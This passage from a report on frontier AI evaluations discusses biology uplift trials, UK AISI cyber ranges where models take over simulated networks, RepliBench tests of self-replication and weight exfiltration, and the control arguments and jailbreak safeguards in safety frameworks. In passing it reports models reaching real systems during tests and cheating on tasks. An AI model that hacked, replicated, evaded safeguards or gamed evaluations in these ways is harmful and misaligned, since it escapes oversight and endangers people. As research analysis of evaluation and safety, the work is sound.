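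The laboratory trial supports this argument only partly. Hong and colleagues had expected cell culture to be difficult because it relies heavily on tacit skill, but more than half of the internet group managed it. Completion rates were much lower for cloning and virus production. Cloning required participants to analyse sequences and choose the right pieces of DNA, which depends largely on knowledge and planning, so better models might solve some of the problems that stopped the novices. Chan and colleagues cite a later analysis arguing that researchers have exaggerated the tacit-skill barrier.

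Automation could also reduce the need for manual skill. Chan and colleagues describe laboratory checks in which a robot followed instructions written by an OpenAI model and correctly assembled pieces of DNA. A person would still need access to the robot and its supplies.

A different objection is that many potential attackers already have laboratory training. Novices' poor technique doesn't protect against them, or against a group with one skilled member. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes expertise, money, equipment and materials as rungs on a ladder, some of which each attacker already has. The same advice might be useless to a novice but give a well-equipped laboratory the last thing it needs.

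Some evidence suggests that skilled people can use models better. In tests of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found that users who knew how to challenge the model caught more of its errors, while others carried them forward. SecureBio concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol gave experts meaningful help on tasks with both harmless and harmful uses, although the experts still had to correct its judgement. OpenAI's *Measuring AI’s capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) reports that GPT-5 found changes that made a molecular cloning protocol 79 times as efficient. This shows that a model can improve real laboratory work, but the experiment did not compare people working with and without the model.

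Experts may still gain less in relative terms because they can already do so much. The specialists who tested Mythos Preview for Anthropic could consistently construct largely feasible catastrophic scenarios, and their median rating of the model was two out of four, which meant it saved them meaningful time. Chan and colleagues expect well-resourced groups to get less relative uplift than others, but note that even a small improvement could matter more in such groups' hands.

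Righetti accepts that his trial directly addressed only whether novices could do laboratory work they otherwise couldn't. He wants researchers to start piloting trials with experts, even though experts are harder to recruit, success is harder to define when the work is new, and the research needs closer oversight. He also proposes running laboratory trials about twice a year to check whether the quicker tests of each model are still a good guide.

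Righetti does not think money is the main obstacle. The 2025 trial cost $1.9 million, less than his $2.9 million figure for LAB-Bench, the question set that US AISI used on o1. But the trial took four people more than a year, and companies released four leading models during it, so a law could not realistically require such a trial for every model. His proposal also assumes that a developer can strengthen a model's safeguards after a bad result, so it excludes downloadable models.

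Harder trials would also need an agreed way to interpret success. If many novices succeeded with models and few without them, the case for stronger safeguards would be clear, though people could still disagree about whether a success rate of 10% or 50% was enough to justify them. If both groups did well, restricting models would do little to reduce the risk, and governments would have more reason to control materials and equipment. If both groups failed, that would be reassuring about novices, but it wouldn't show what a trained biologist could do with the same model.

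## From cyber and autonomy scores to real attacks and real work

Testers can build a computer network and let a model attack it, so hacking tests can come much closer to the harm they are meant to predict than biological tests, where nobody can let a model build a weapon. The equivalent for autonomy is to give a model a real job and ask people who normally do that job to mark the result. Testers have now done both, and the results differ from those of simpler tests, though not in the same way for hacking as for autonomy.

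### Single challenges and chained attacks

UK AISI tested o1 on 47 single hacking challenges. By spring 2026 it had 95, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The institute calls these narrow tasks because each tests a specific skill in a self-contained setting. No model could complete an expert-level task before April 2025. A year later, GPT-5.5 averaged 71.4% on expert-level tasks and Claude Mythos Preview averaged 68.6%.

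A real intrusion requires many such skills in sequence. UK AISI's cyber range The Last Ones simulates a company network of about 20 machines, and a full takeover takes 32 steps. The institute estimates a human expert would need about 20 hours. Its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported in April 2026 that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the takeover, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model.

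GPT-5.5 finished in 2 of 10 attempts a few weeks later. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) presented this as a sign that the head start promised to defenders was disappearing. The two scores are too close to show a difference between the models. The 95% Wilson interval is about 11% to 60% for 3 successes in 10 attempts, and about 6% to 51% for 2.

Other models had similar scores on narrow tasks but different results on the range. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared two downloadable models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with older closed models. On 70 narrow tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 at all four levels of difficulty. On The Last Ones, it kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5 on the narrow tasks but fell behind a weaker model, Sonnet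 4.5, on the range.

UK AISI treats these range results as weaker evidence than the narrow scores, because it has far fewer ranges than tasks. It also can't tell whether a stalled model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or lost track of a long plan.

The security company Irregular found a similar pattern when it compared two OpenAI models on three sets of tests. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives these average success rates, except in the last row, which shows the share of challenges solved:

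| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Single challenges: attacking simulated networks | 94% | 100% |
| Single challenges: finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
| Single challenges: evading detection | 51% | 52% |
| Multi-stage attack scenarios | 27% | 59% |
| Real software and hardware | 15% | 38% |

GPT-5.6 Sol already scored so close to full marks on two of the three kinds of single challenge that a better model could score only slightly higher. Small differences in reliability also compound over a long attack. If a model completes each step with probability q, it completes n steps in a row with probability q^n. A model that is 95% reliable at each step would finish a 32-step attack 19% of the time, and a model that is 99% reliable would finish it 72% of the time. On 95 separate tasks of the same difficulty as those steps, the two models would differ by only about four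 tasks. Real attacks don't follow this formula exactly, because steps vary in difficulty and a model can often retry one that fails.

A poor score on a hard single skill can mislead in the opposite direction. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) used ExploitBench, which gives a model 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web programs. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious result, running any code the attacker likes on the target, while the most capable models did so on 20 of the 41 flaws on average. Yet Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones in one of ten attempts, because that range contains planted weaknesses that an attacker can use without being good at the hardest kind of exploit. A developer that relied on the 41 failures to argue that Kimi K3 could not take over a company network would have been wrong, at least for a small,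 badly defended one.

Irregular's FrontierCyber tests, which use real software and hardware, come closer to what attackers face. The 226 challenges have no planted flaws, and some require the model to discover a new one. GPT-6 Astra found several previously unknown vulnerabilities, including one in a widely used database system that let it run commands on the server. But it failed most of the medium and hard challenges and every one in the top category, "Elite". Irregular's difficulty ratings were predictions, and they poorly matched how these models performed. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14% of the easy challenges, 15% of the medium ones and 17% of the hard ones.

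### A network built to be secure

The Last Ones, a cyber range, has no active defenders, few defensive tools and no penalty for setting off alarms. In April, UK AISI wrote that it could not say whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system. It also wrote that undefended ranges would soon be too easy to separate the best models, and it then built harder ones.

The hardest cyber range so far, Zero Energy, simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research. UK AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. According to *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the aim was to see whether models could find a way into a network where nobody had deliberately left one. The corporate, management and research systems are separate, internal traffic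 is signed or encrypted, and administrators have to use a dedicated workstation, according to Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The models started with a connection to the network but no passwords, and had to recover the scrambled form of the research network's main administrator password.

UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported on December 1 that both models had succeeded in every completed run and that GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives the totals for completed runs as 12 of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 of 11 for GPT-6 Astra. If the runs were independent, 12 successes in 12 would put the 95% lower bound on the success rate at 78%, by the same calculation that gives an upper bound for a model that fails every run.

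GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Besides running standard hacking tools, the models formed hypotheses about the protected services, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired tools of their own, which UK AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges.

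Several conditions made the task easier than a real attack on a network of this kind:

- The testers had switched off the models' cyber safeguards.
- The network had automatic protection on its machines, but no security team and no person or AI system responding to the intrusion.
- A Windows feature that protects stored passwords was off, because it did not work well inside a simulation.
- The machines had no security updates from September 2026 or later.
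- A mistake in the router's settings let the models pretend to be inside the network, so they could reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer ones.

The router mistake matters most for the claim that the models found their own way in. UK AISI had not planted it, and real networks contain mistakes too. But the models skipped a stage the designers had meant them to complete, so the result doesn't show that they could have completed that stage.

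Other conditions may have made the task harder. The network had no real users to trick and none of the neglected old systems that attackers often exploit. UK AISI also notes that a better scaffold, a larger budget or a person guiding the model could improve the results. It did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker.

Irregular had concluded that GPT-6 Astra's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". That conclusion is compatible with the Zero Energy result if "hardened" means something different in each case. Irregular's targets were individual products, while Zero Energy was a network in which the models could combine what they learned on several systems. A threshold that refers to "hardened" systems therefore needs to specify which protections those systems have.

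### How quickly a test wears out

| Result published | Range | Model | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| April 2026 | The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 2 of 10 |
| May 2026 | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| July 2026 | The Last Ones | Kimi K3 | 1 of 10 |
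| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

Cooling Tower simulates an attack on an industrial control system. As of April, no model had completed it, and Mythos Preview had got stuck in the office part of the network. In May, UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of the same model had completed it. A pre-release test of the earlier version would have missed this change, and nobody could have inferred it from the model's name.

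The change on Zero Energy was even more abrupt. Henry de Zoete, UK AISI's chief executive, wrote that the institute had expected the range to stay difficult for a lot longer. A model must complete a chain of steps to succeed, which helps explain the sudden change. When its reliability at each step is mediocre, it almost never finishes, so its success rate stays near zero even as it improves. Once its reliability is high, a small further improvement takes it from occasional to regular success.

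If a rule counts only complete runs, a score of zero is therefore poor evidence that a model is far from completing one. The average number of steps completed gives earlier warning. Opus 4.6 got halfway through The Last Ones before any model had finished it. Zero Energy has no planned route with numbered steps, so it is harder to tell how close a failed run came. UK AISI would have to judge this from the transcripts, or from intermediate goals that any successful attacker must reach.

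A range that the best models always beat can still show when models that anyone can download reach the same level, as The Last Ones did with Kimi K3. But it can't rank the leading models, and Zero Energy took longer to build than many models last before they are replaced.

### What attacks in the world show so far

If models are this capable, their effects might be visible outside the laboratory. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* cites figures from the security firm VulnCheck showing more than 100,000 software vulnerabilities recorded in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for all of 2025. VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. The share that attackers exploit stayed near 1.4%.

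The share of vulnerabilities that attackers exploited stayed stable, but the total number of vulnerabilities grew much larger. If the share was 1.4% in both years, the number exploited rose from under 700 to about 1,400. The number of attacks could have changed differently, because attackers may use one flaw against a single company or against thousands. Attackers may also start using some of this year's vulnerabilities later, which would raise the share.

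British officials' account of the attacks changed during the autumn. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported on September 22 that software makers had issued fixes at record rates since June but nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. On November 3, officials still said that exploitation had not risen with the number of known flaws, according to Martin's *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*. Three weeks later, the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September.

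Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* reports that the NCSC found attackers using software that security professionals wrote to test their clients' defences, together with cheap downloadable models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. None of the weaknesses they exploited was new, and the tools gave them no ability that a typical attacker lacked, but the attacks had become faster, cheaper and more persistent.

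This evidence does not confirm that high scores on ranges predict serious attacks. The attackers the NCSC describes did not need the skills that Zero Energy tests. Vendors and researchers who were looking for vulnerabilities may have found most of the added ones, and each one they fix makes attacks harder. Officials also detect AI assistance imperfectly, so part of the rise they report could come from looking for it more carefully.

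The evidence doesn't refute the tests either. UK AISI measured what models could do without safeguards, while most attackers have to use weaker models or get past the protections. In UK AISI's comparison, GLM-5.2 performed like leading models released four to seven months earlier. If that delay persisted, attackers wouldn't get downloadable models as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra until 2027. The institute warns, however, that its estimate doesn't predict whether such models will match the most recent jumps. Defenders have also responded to warnings based partly on these tests. If their repairs prevented attacks, the tests would have succeeded, but the low number of attacks would look the same as if the warnings had been wrong.

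Tests that went wrong provide more direct evidence. Over the summer, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security evaluations. The same thing happened in the incident UK AISI disclosed in August. In most of the companies' cases, the models got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed passwords. These cases show that leading models can break into some real targets without human help. They don't give a success rate, because nobody chose the targets as a sample or counted the ones the models failed to enter.

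Better field evidence would need to show which model was used in an attack, how much humans helped and what defences the victim had. UK AISI says it will track how AI systems perform when security teams use them to find flaws and test live networks. Those results would include failed attempts, which victims rarely report.

### Replication and time horizons

UK AISI published RepliBench in April 2025 to measure the skills a model would need to replicate itself. *RepliBench* (Black, Stickland and colleagues, 2025) divides replication into four parts: obtaining resources, copying the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) out of their secure location, getting a copy to run on new computers, and keeping it running for a long time. The suite has 86 tasks in 20 families.

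The best of five models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a Pass@10 score above 50% on 15 of the 20 families, and on 9 when only the hardest versions counted. The models could rent cloud computers and write programs that spread themselves. They struggled to pass the identity checks that financial and cloud companies use, and to set up copies that would survive for long. Black and colleagues concluded that the models did not yet pose a credible threat of replicating themselves.

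Breaking replication into parts makes it safe to test, because no model has to escape to get a high score. It also supports the inability argument, since a model that can't do one necessary part can't do the whole by itself. But someone outside could supply the missing part, for instance by passing an identity check for the model. And as the hacking results show, a model that scores high on every part might still be unable to combine them. The 2025 scores don't apply to current models, which are far better at long tasks.

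Most autonomy results now take the form of a time horizon. Testers first find out how long each task takes skilled people, then run a model on all the tasks and fit a curve to its successes and failures. In the method that Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced for METR in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, the chance that a model completes a task that takes people a time t is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

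where h is the model's horizon and β (beta) determines how quickly its success rate falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half, which is why the usual horizon refers to 50% success. Suppose that h is 60 minutes and β is 1. The model would then complete a two-hour task a third of the time and an eight-hour task a ninth of the time. Its horizon at 80% success would be 15 minutes. With a β of 2, success falls more steeply around one hour, and the 80% horizon would be 30 minutes.

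A four-hour horizon doesn't mean that a model can work unsupervised for four hours, or that it takes four hours to do the task. UK AISI also warns that models fail some tasks that people do quickly but easily complete others that people find hard.

The human times are uncertain. To estimate its cyber time horizons, UK AISI timed people on just over a third of its tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. Only six tasks take eight hours or more, and few people have attempted them.

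Those six tasks also show how the method fails. With a cap of 2.5 million tokens, Mythos Preview completed all six every time. GPT-5.5 reliably completed five, and also the sixth once the institute removed the cap. When a model solves every task, a longer horizon always fits the data at least as well as a shorter one, so the curve has no best estimate. UK AISI found that success rates without the cap were too high to calculate a horizon. METR had a similar shortage of long tasks with GPT-5.6 Sol when it excluded attempts that involved cheating.

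The trend is more reliable than any single estimate. In November 2025, UK AISI estimated that cyber horizons were doubling every eight months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months, and it stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model was left out. METR's results for software imply a doubling time of 4.2 months since late 2024, or about a sevenfold increase per year. The two groups use different tasks, so the growth is unlikely to be an accident of one suite, but both use tasks that a computer can mark.

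### When people mark the work

Automatic marking favours models in several ways. It requires a precise goal that a program can check, but much of the difficulty of real work lies in deciding what the goal should be. Such tasks suit the way developers train models, because reinforcement learning also needs answers that a program can mark. A model can often run similar checks itself and keep trying until they pass. Automatic marking also leaves out anything the program's author did not think to check, such as whether a colleague could understand the code.

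METR has measured part of this effect by asking people to review code that had already passed its tests. In *Algorithmic vs. Holistic Evaluation* (2025), it gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 tasks from large open-source projects. The model's code passed the projects' tests on 38% of the tasks, but none of that code could be added to the project without changes. Common problems were missing documentation and too few tests. METR estimated that a developer would need 20 to 30 minutes to fix a typical passing attempt, about a third of the time the whole task would take, so giving these attempts a score of zero would hide the useful work the model had done.

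A larger comparison, *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (METR, 2026), used SWE-bench Verified, the software benchmark that OpenAI no longer reports. Maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project, reviewed repairs by models from mid-2024 to late 2025. They would have rejected about half of the repairs that passed the automatic tests. This estimate allows for the maintainers' inconsistency, since they also rejected some of the original human repairs when they saw them again. METR notes that the models could not respond to the reviews, as a human programmer would, so the result is not a limit on what they could do with feedback.

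Both studies used models that are now old. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, has tested six newer ones on tasks from its own work. Its staff graded the results by hand against the standard Epoch expects of its employees. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026) reports that no model met that standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points more, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark results.

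The models mostly failed on judgement. In research tasks, they reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and had trouble picking out the important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, so asking a model to check itself would not have solved the problem. Results were better on a more clearly defined job, analysing a data centre, where two Claude models performed at the level of a contractor.

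Epoch's tasks come from one organisation with high standards, and a model can save its users a lot of time without meeting those standards. The test is still a useful check on time horizons. UK AISI found that success on hour-long software tasks rose from under 5% in late 2023 to over 40% in 2025, and horizons have grown rapidly since. That growth is real, but Epoch's results show that a model can be very good at the parts of a job a program can mark and still leave much of the job undone.

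### Why the two gaps differ

Within a few weeks, GPT-6.2 Astra beat the hardest British cyber range in every run and did not meet Epoch's standard on any task. The difference comes partly from how success is judged. An attack works if the intruder gains access to the computer, however clumsy the method. In software and research, another person has to accept the work, so an automatic score misses part of what counts as success.

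| | Hacking | Software and research |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic score compared with closer tests | Hid large differences between models on chained attacks | Too high: maintainers would reject about half of passing repairs |
| Main reasons a score may be too high | No active defenders, planted or accidental weaknesses | Precise goals, unmarked faults in quality |
| Main reasons a score may be too low | Limited budgets, no human help | No feedback from reviewers |
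| Evidence from real use | More AI-assisted attacks, with no success rate | Work graded by the people who normally do it |

For ordinary work, automatic scores overstated the share of acceptable repairs by about a factor of two, though this comes from one set of tasks and models that are now at least a year old. There is no comparable figure for hacking, because nobody has measured what share of successful range attacks would also succeed against a defended company. Narrow scores understated how far GPT-6 Astra had moved ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol, but a successful run on a range without defenders may overstate what either model could do against a security team.

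Poor judgement at work also gives only limited reassurance about danger. An attacker doesn't need code that a maintainer would accept, and can discard a hundred failed attempts if one succeeds. Replication falls between ordinary work and attacks. A copied model only has to run, which a program can check, but keeping copies running for months while people try to shut them down would require the planning and self-correction that Epoch found lacking.

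## Whether test results decide what is released

Developers can't tell from a test score how likely a disaster is, so they have to decide which scores would worry them and how they would respond. In September 2023, Anthropic published the first policy setting out these decisions. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, count 11 other companies that have since adopted similar policies.

### From a score to a decision

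A company starts with a threat model, an account of who might cause harm and how a model would help them. It then sets a capability threshold. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) defines one for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as the ability to "significantly assist" people with a basic scientific education in obtaining, producing or deploying them. No test measures this directly, so the company chooses proxies and sets an early-warning level below the threshold. When a model reaches that level, the company has time to investigate and prepare safeguards, which must be ready before it releases a model that reaches the threshold.

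Phuong (2024), in *Dangerous Capability Evals*, described Google DeepMind's version of this plan, in which tests would trigger some time before an ability became dangerous and the company would then add protections. But she called the link between the tests and the threat models "very rough", and said the tests were not yet hard enough to justify drastic action. It was also unclear how much time a warning would give. Most scores had risen by about 20% in the two or three months between two Gemini models, and her team then gained roughly another 30% in a few weeks just by trying harder to draw out the model's ability. More effort on the same model could therefore use up a margin meant to cover months of progress.

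OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two thresholds. A model rated "High" needs sufficient safeguards before release, and one rated "Critical" also needs them during development. No score triggers either rating automatically. OpenAI explained when it updated the policy that a group of its leaders reviews separate reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards, then advises the company's leadership on whether the model is safe enough to deploy.

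Vague thresholds leave these leaders a lot of discretion. Zach Stein-Perlman, who scrutinises AI companies' safety practices on the website AI Lab Watch, noted that OpenAI's High threshold for biology could mean enabling 0.01% of novices or all of them (AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*). *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored 12 companies' policies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. A company that copied its competitors' best practices would score 54%, so the companies could avoid at least some of the vagueness. These scores cover only written policies, and a company may be more careful in practice than its policy requires.

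### The inability argument and what replaces it

When a model stays below the threshold, the developer can defend its release with the inability argument:

1. Someone who wanted to cause the harm would need a model with a particular ability.
2. A model with that ability would score above a certain level on the tests.
3. The testers drew out the best performance that users could get, and the model did not hold back.
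4. The model scored below that level.
5. The model therefore lacks the ability, and releasing it would add little to the risk.

Running the tests establishes only the fourth step. The threat model has to justify the first, and the second and third depend on how well the tests match the real activity and how hard the testers tried. The conclusion is no longer valid once better tools or further training give the model new abilities.

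A high score defeats the argument that a model is too weak to be dangerous, but it doesn't prove that the model is dangerous, so developers need a rule for uncertain cases. In 2025, Anthropic's policy required stronger safeguards unless the company had determined that a model was sufficiently far below the capability threshold. An inconclusive test therefore led to the same safeguards as a high score.

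If developers can no longer show that a model is unable to cause a harm, they can argue that safeguards will prevent it (a control argument) or that the model is unlikely to attempt it (an alignment argument). Alignment arguments mostly concern what a model does on its own initiative, so developers rely on control arguments when the threat comes from human attackers.

Anthropic's control argument about biological weapons starts from experts' advice that an attacker would need a model's help repeatedly over a long period. The model's safeguards would block most of those requests, so the attacker would need a "universal jailbreak", a way of prompting that reliably gets past the safeguards. Anthropic tries to make such jailbreaks hard to find, pays outsiders to report any they discover, and aims to fix them within days or weeks. It also has to stop anyone from stealing the model, since a thief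 could run it without the safeguards.

The main evidence for this argument comes from people trying to break the safeguards. Capability tests still contribute, because some jailbreaks make a model much less capable and therefore much less useful to an attacker. Anthropic (2025) tried out a different kind of report for risks from a model's own behaviour. It assessed the chance that misaligned actions by Claude Opus 4 would lead to a catastrophe, and METR reviewed the report.

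### Stronger biology safeguards for Claude Opus 4

Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of protections it had not used for any earlier model. Separate models called classifiers checked users' requests and the model's answers, and blocked help with biological weapons. More than 100 security controls, including limits on how fast data could leave the company's systems, protected the model's weights.

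Tests had influenced this decision before Opus 4 was ready. Anthropic had judged Claude 3.7 Sonnet far enough below the threshold to release without ASL-3, but noticed that it had improved on tasks related to biological weapons. The company then decided to apply ASL-3 protections to its next frontier model whether or not tests showed they were necessary. Opus 4 was clearly better than 3.7 Sonnet on some of those tasks, and some outside specialists found it qualitatively different from any model they had tested. Anthropic said it could not rule out that Opus 4 needed ASL-3, but it never determined that the model did.

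The Opus 4 results therefore confirmed a precaution that Anthropic had already chosen. Testing had a more direct effect on the release of Claude Sonnet 4, which came out alongside Opus 4. Sonnet 4 showed more modest gains in biology, and Anthropic relied on the inability argument to release it without ASL-3 protections.

Critics focused on ASL-4, the next level up, which Anthropic had promised in 2023 to define by the time it reached ASL-3. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* points out that the company's policy in May 2025 did not publicly define ASL-4, although Anthropic said it had ruled out that Opus 4 needed it. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked.

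Anthropic (2026) reported that it had continued to improve the new safeguards, that their cost was reasonable, and that some other companies had adopted similar classifiers. This is good evidence that uncertain test results can lead to useful precautions, at least when they are affordable.

### The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to a small number of partners for defensive security work and did not release it to the public. In the company's tests, the model had found and exploited previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Anthropic thought attackers could use the same abilities if it released the model widely.

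Test findings clearly changed this release, but Anthropic's written thresholds did not require the change. Anthropic wrote in the model's system card that the restriction "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements", meaning its voluntary safety policy. The version then in force had no threshold for hacking. For the risks it did cover, Anthropic concluded that the chance of a catastrophe remained low. A company that did only what this policy required could have released the model to everyone.

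The system card also describes an earlier decision about use inside the company. Before letting staff use an early version widely, Anthropic spent 24 hours checking, for the first time, whether the model might damage internal systems. Early signs of strong abilities during training had prompted the check, so Anthropic acted on an informal warning before the full suite of tests was complete.

Anthropic later admitted more partners to the programme, called Project Glasswing. In *Expanding Project Glasswing*, it estimated that for most of these partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Just Security reported that, despite the restriction, at least one group had gained unauthorised access to the model through one of Anthropic's vendors. It argued that limiting the release would only gain time, since other companies would develop similar abilities. GPT-5.5's similar score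 on a UK AISI cyber range a few weeks later supports that argument. Even so, a few weeks can help defenders who know which flaws to fix.

### OpenAI's "Critical" rating for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's policy had a larger role in the release of GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 7, 2026) announced that, after several days of tests and expert assessments, the company could not rule out a Critical rating for hacking. A model meets that threshold if it can develop working attacks on previously unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring all uses of the model as an agent.

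The company confirmed the rating on September 1. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that it combined automated benchmarks with expert assessments. Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench was weak evidence because of contamination. In one task, it failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled and used a different one instead. On OpenAI's newer version of the test, which used 20 serious flaws, Astra also found and exploited two unreported flaws. In the expert assessments, it broke out of a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account.

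Twenty tasks and a few demonstrations are enough to show that a model can do something. But OpenAI's threshold refers to "many" hardened systems, and the company described successful attacks on one browser and one operating system. OpenAI had to decide how far to generalise from these few successes, and it chose the more cautious rating despite Irregular's doubts about fully hardened targets.

OpenAI released Astra on September 3, less than four weeks after the first announcement. It had delayed parts of the model's development and release, trained Astra to refuse more requests, and at first limited access to its most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers. Some of the disruption came from a two-week pause in certain training after the Hugging Face incident, which did not involve Astra.

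The case for release then depended on the safeguards. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of attempts to jailbreak it for hacking help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Other protections had to catch the remaining requests, about one in 12. OpenAI acknowledged in its *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra's reasoning was also harder to monitor than its predecessor's. The rating led to stronger safeguards and a short delay, but readers have to judge the safeguards separately to know whether the release was safe.

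The companies chose what to publish about these three decisions, and nobody can observe what they would have done without the tests. Commercial caution or fear of bad publicity might have led to some of the same precautions. Still, Anthropic and OpenAI each accepted delays, costs or lost customers after worrying results, so it is hard to argue that they ignore their tests.

### What company reports leave unexplained

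It is much harder to tell how a company decided that a model was safe enough without new precautions. In *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (AI Lab Watch, June 2025), Stein-Perlman found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind usually published their scores but rarely explained why those scores implied safety or what result would have changed their minds.

OpenAI's o3 was Stein-Perlman's clearest example. The company said its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, an ability that would have earned them a High rating. It reported four biology tests. o3 matched or beat the expert baseline on three, and OpenAI described the fourth as close to saturation, meaning that models scored too well for it to be informative. Stein-Perlman thought these results suggested a dangerous ability, and he could find no explanation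 of why OpenAI had concluded otherwise.

Stein-Perlman questioned whether Anthropic's tests of Claude 3.7 Sonnet had drawn out the model's full ability. On part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, Anthropic reported a score of 0.24 for the model and 0.21 for its predecessor. METR had already obtained a score of 0.51 with the predecessor. That was 0.30 higher than Anthropic's score for the same model, ten times the difference Anthropic found between the two models. Anthropic had noted that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's because its internal infrastructure differed, but Stein-Perlman wanted a fuller explanation.

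Stein-Perlman also criticised the reasoning behind the decision on Sonnet 4. Anthropic repeatedly observed that it was less capable than Opus 4, which does not show that it lacked dangerous abilities. At Google DeepMind, allowing several attempts raised the score on an AI research test from about 0.15 to 0.72. He says he picked these examples because they looked bad, so they don't show how common such problems are. A company can also explain a correct conclusion poorly. When other researchers repeated some of Meta's hacking tests with better methods, one score rose from 5% to 100%, but Stein-Perlman did not think the model was dangerous.

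A more systematic comparison in October 2025 supported his main complaint. Reed and colleagues checked the reports on o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro against STREAM, a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests. Sixteen of the 23 criteria were partly met by at least one report, and no report met the other seven. No company gave an example question, fully described how it elicited its model's capabilities, or stated concretely what evidence would falsify its conclusions.

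The three reports also differed. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one o3 test and 8 of 22 for another, while Google DeepMind met at most 5 of 19 for any test of Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google DeepMind also left out human scores. When Reed and colleagues added them, Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the experts on three of six tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three, which makes a claim that the model lacks these abilities look much weaker. However, the companies wrote their reports before STREAM existed, and the comparison did not cover human uplift studies or red teaming.

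Outside evaluators also leave things out of their reports. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) rated 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to early 2025 on a scale from 0 to 2. The reports averaged 1.25 for describing what the testers evaluated, 0.35 for the testers' access and resources, and 0.15 for how the testers were chosen and paid. The joint British and American report on o1 was among the best, averaging 1.25 overall.

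### Whether the 2026 reports do better

OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra addresses part of Stein-Perlman's criticism by giving an "indicative threshold" for each of four tests related to Critical biological ability, along with why OpenAI chose it. The tests measure how well a model predicts the results of laboratory experiments, using mostly unpublished data. A higher score is better on the first three.

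| Task | Indicative threshold | Astra's best result |
|---|---|---|
| Predict which altered gene-therapy viruses will assemble | 0.60 | 0.528 |
| Predict how mutations change a human protein's function | 0.60 | 0.40 |
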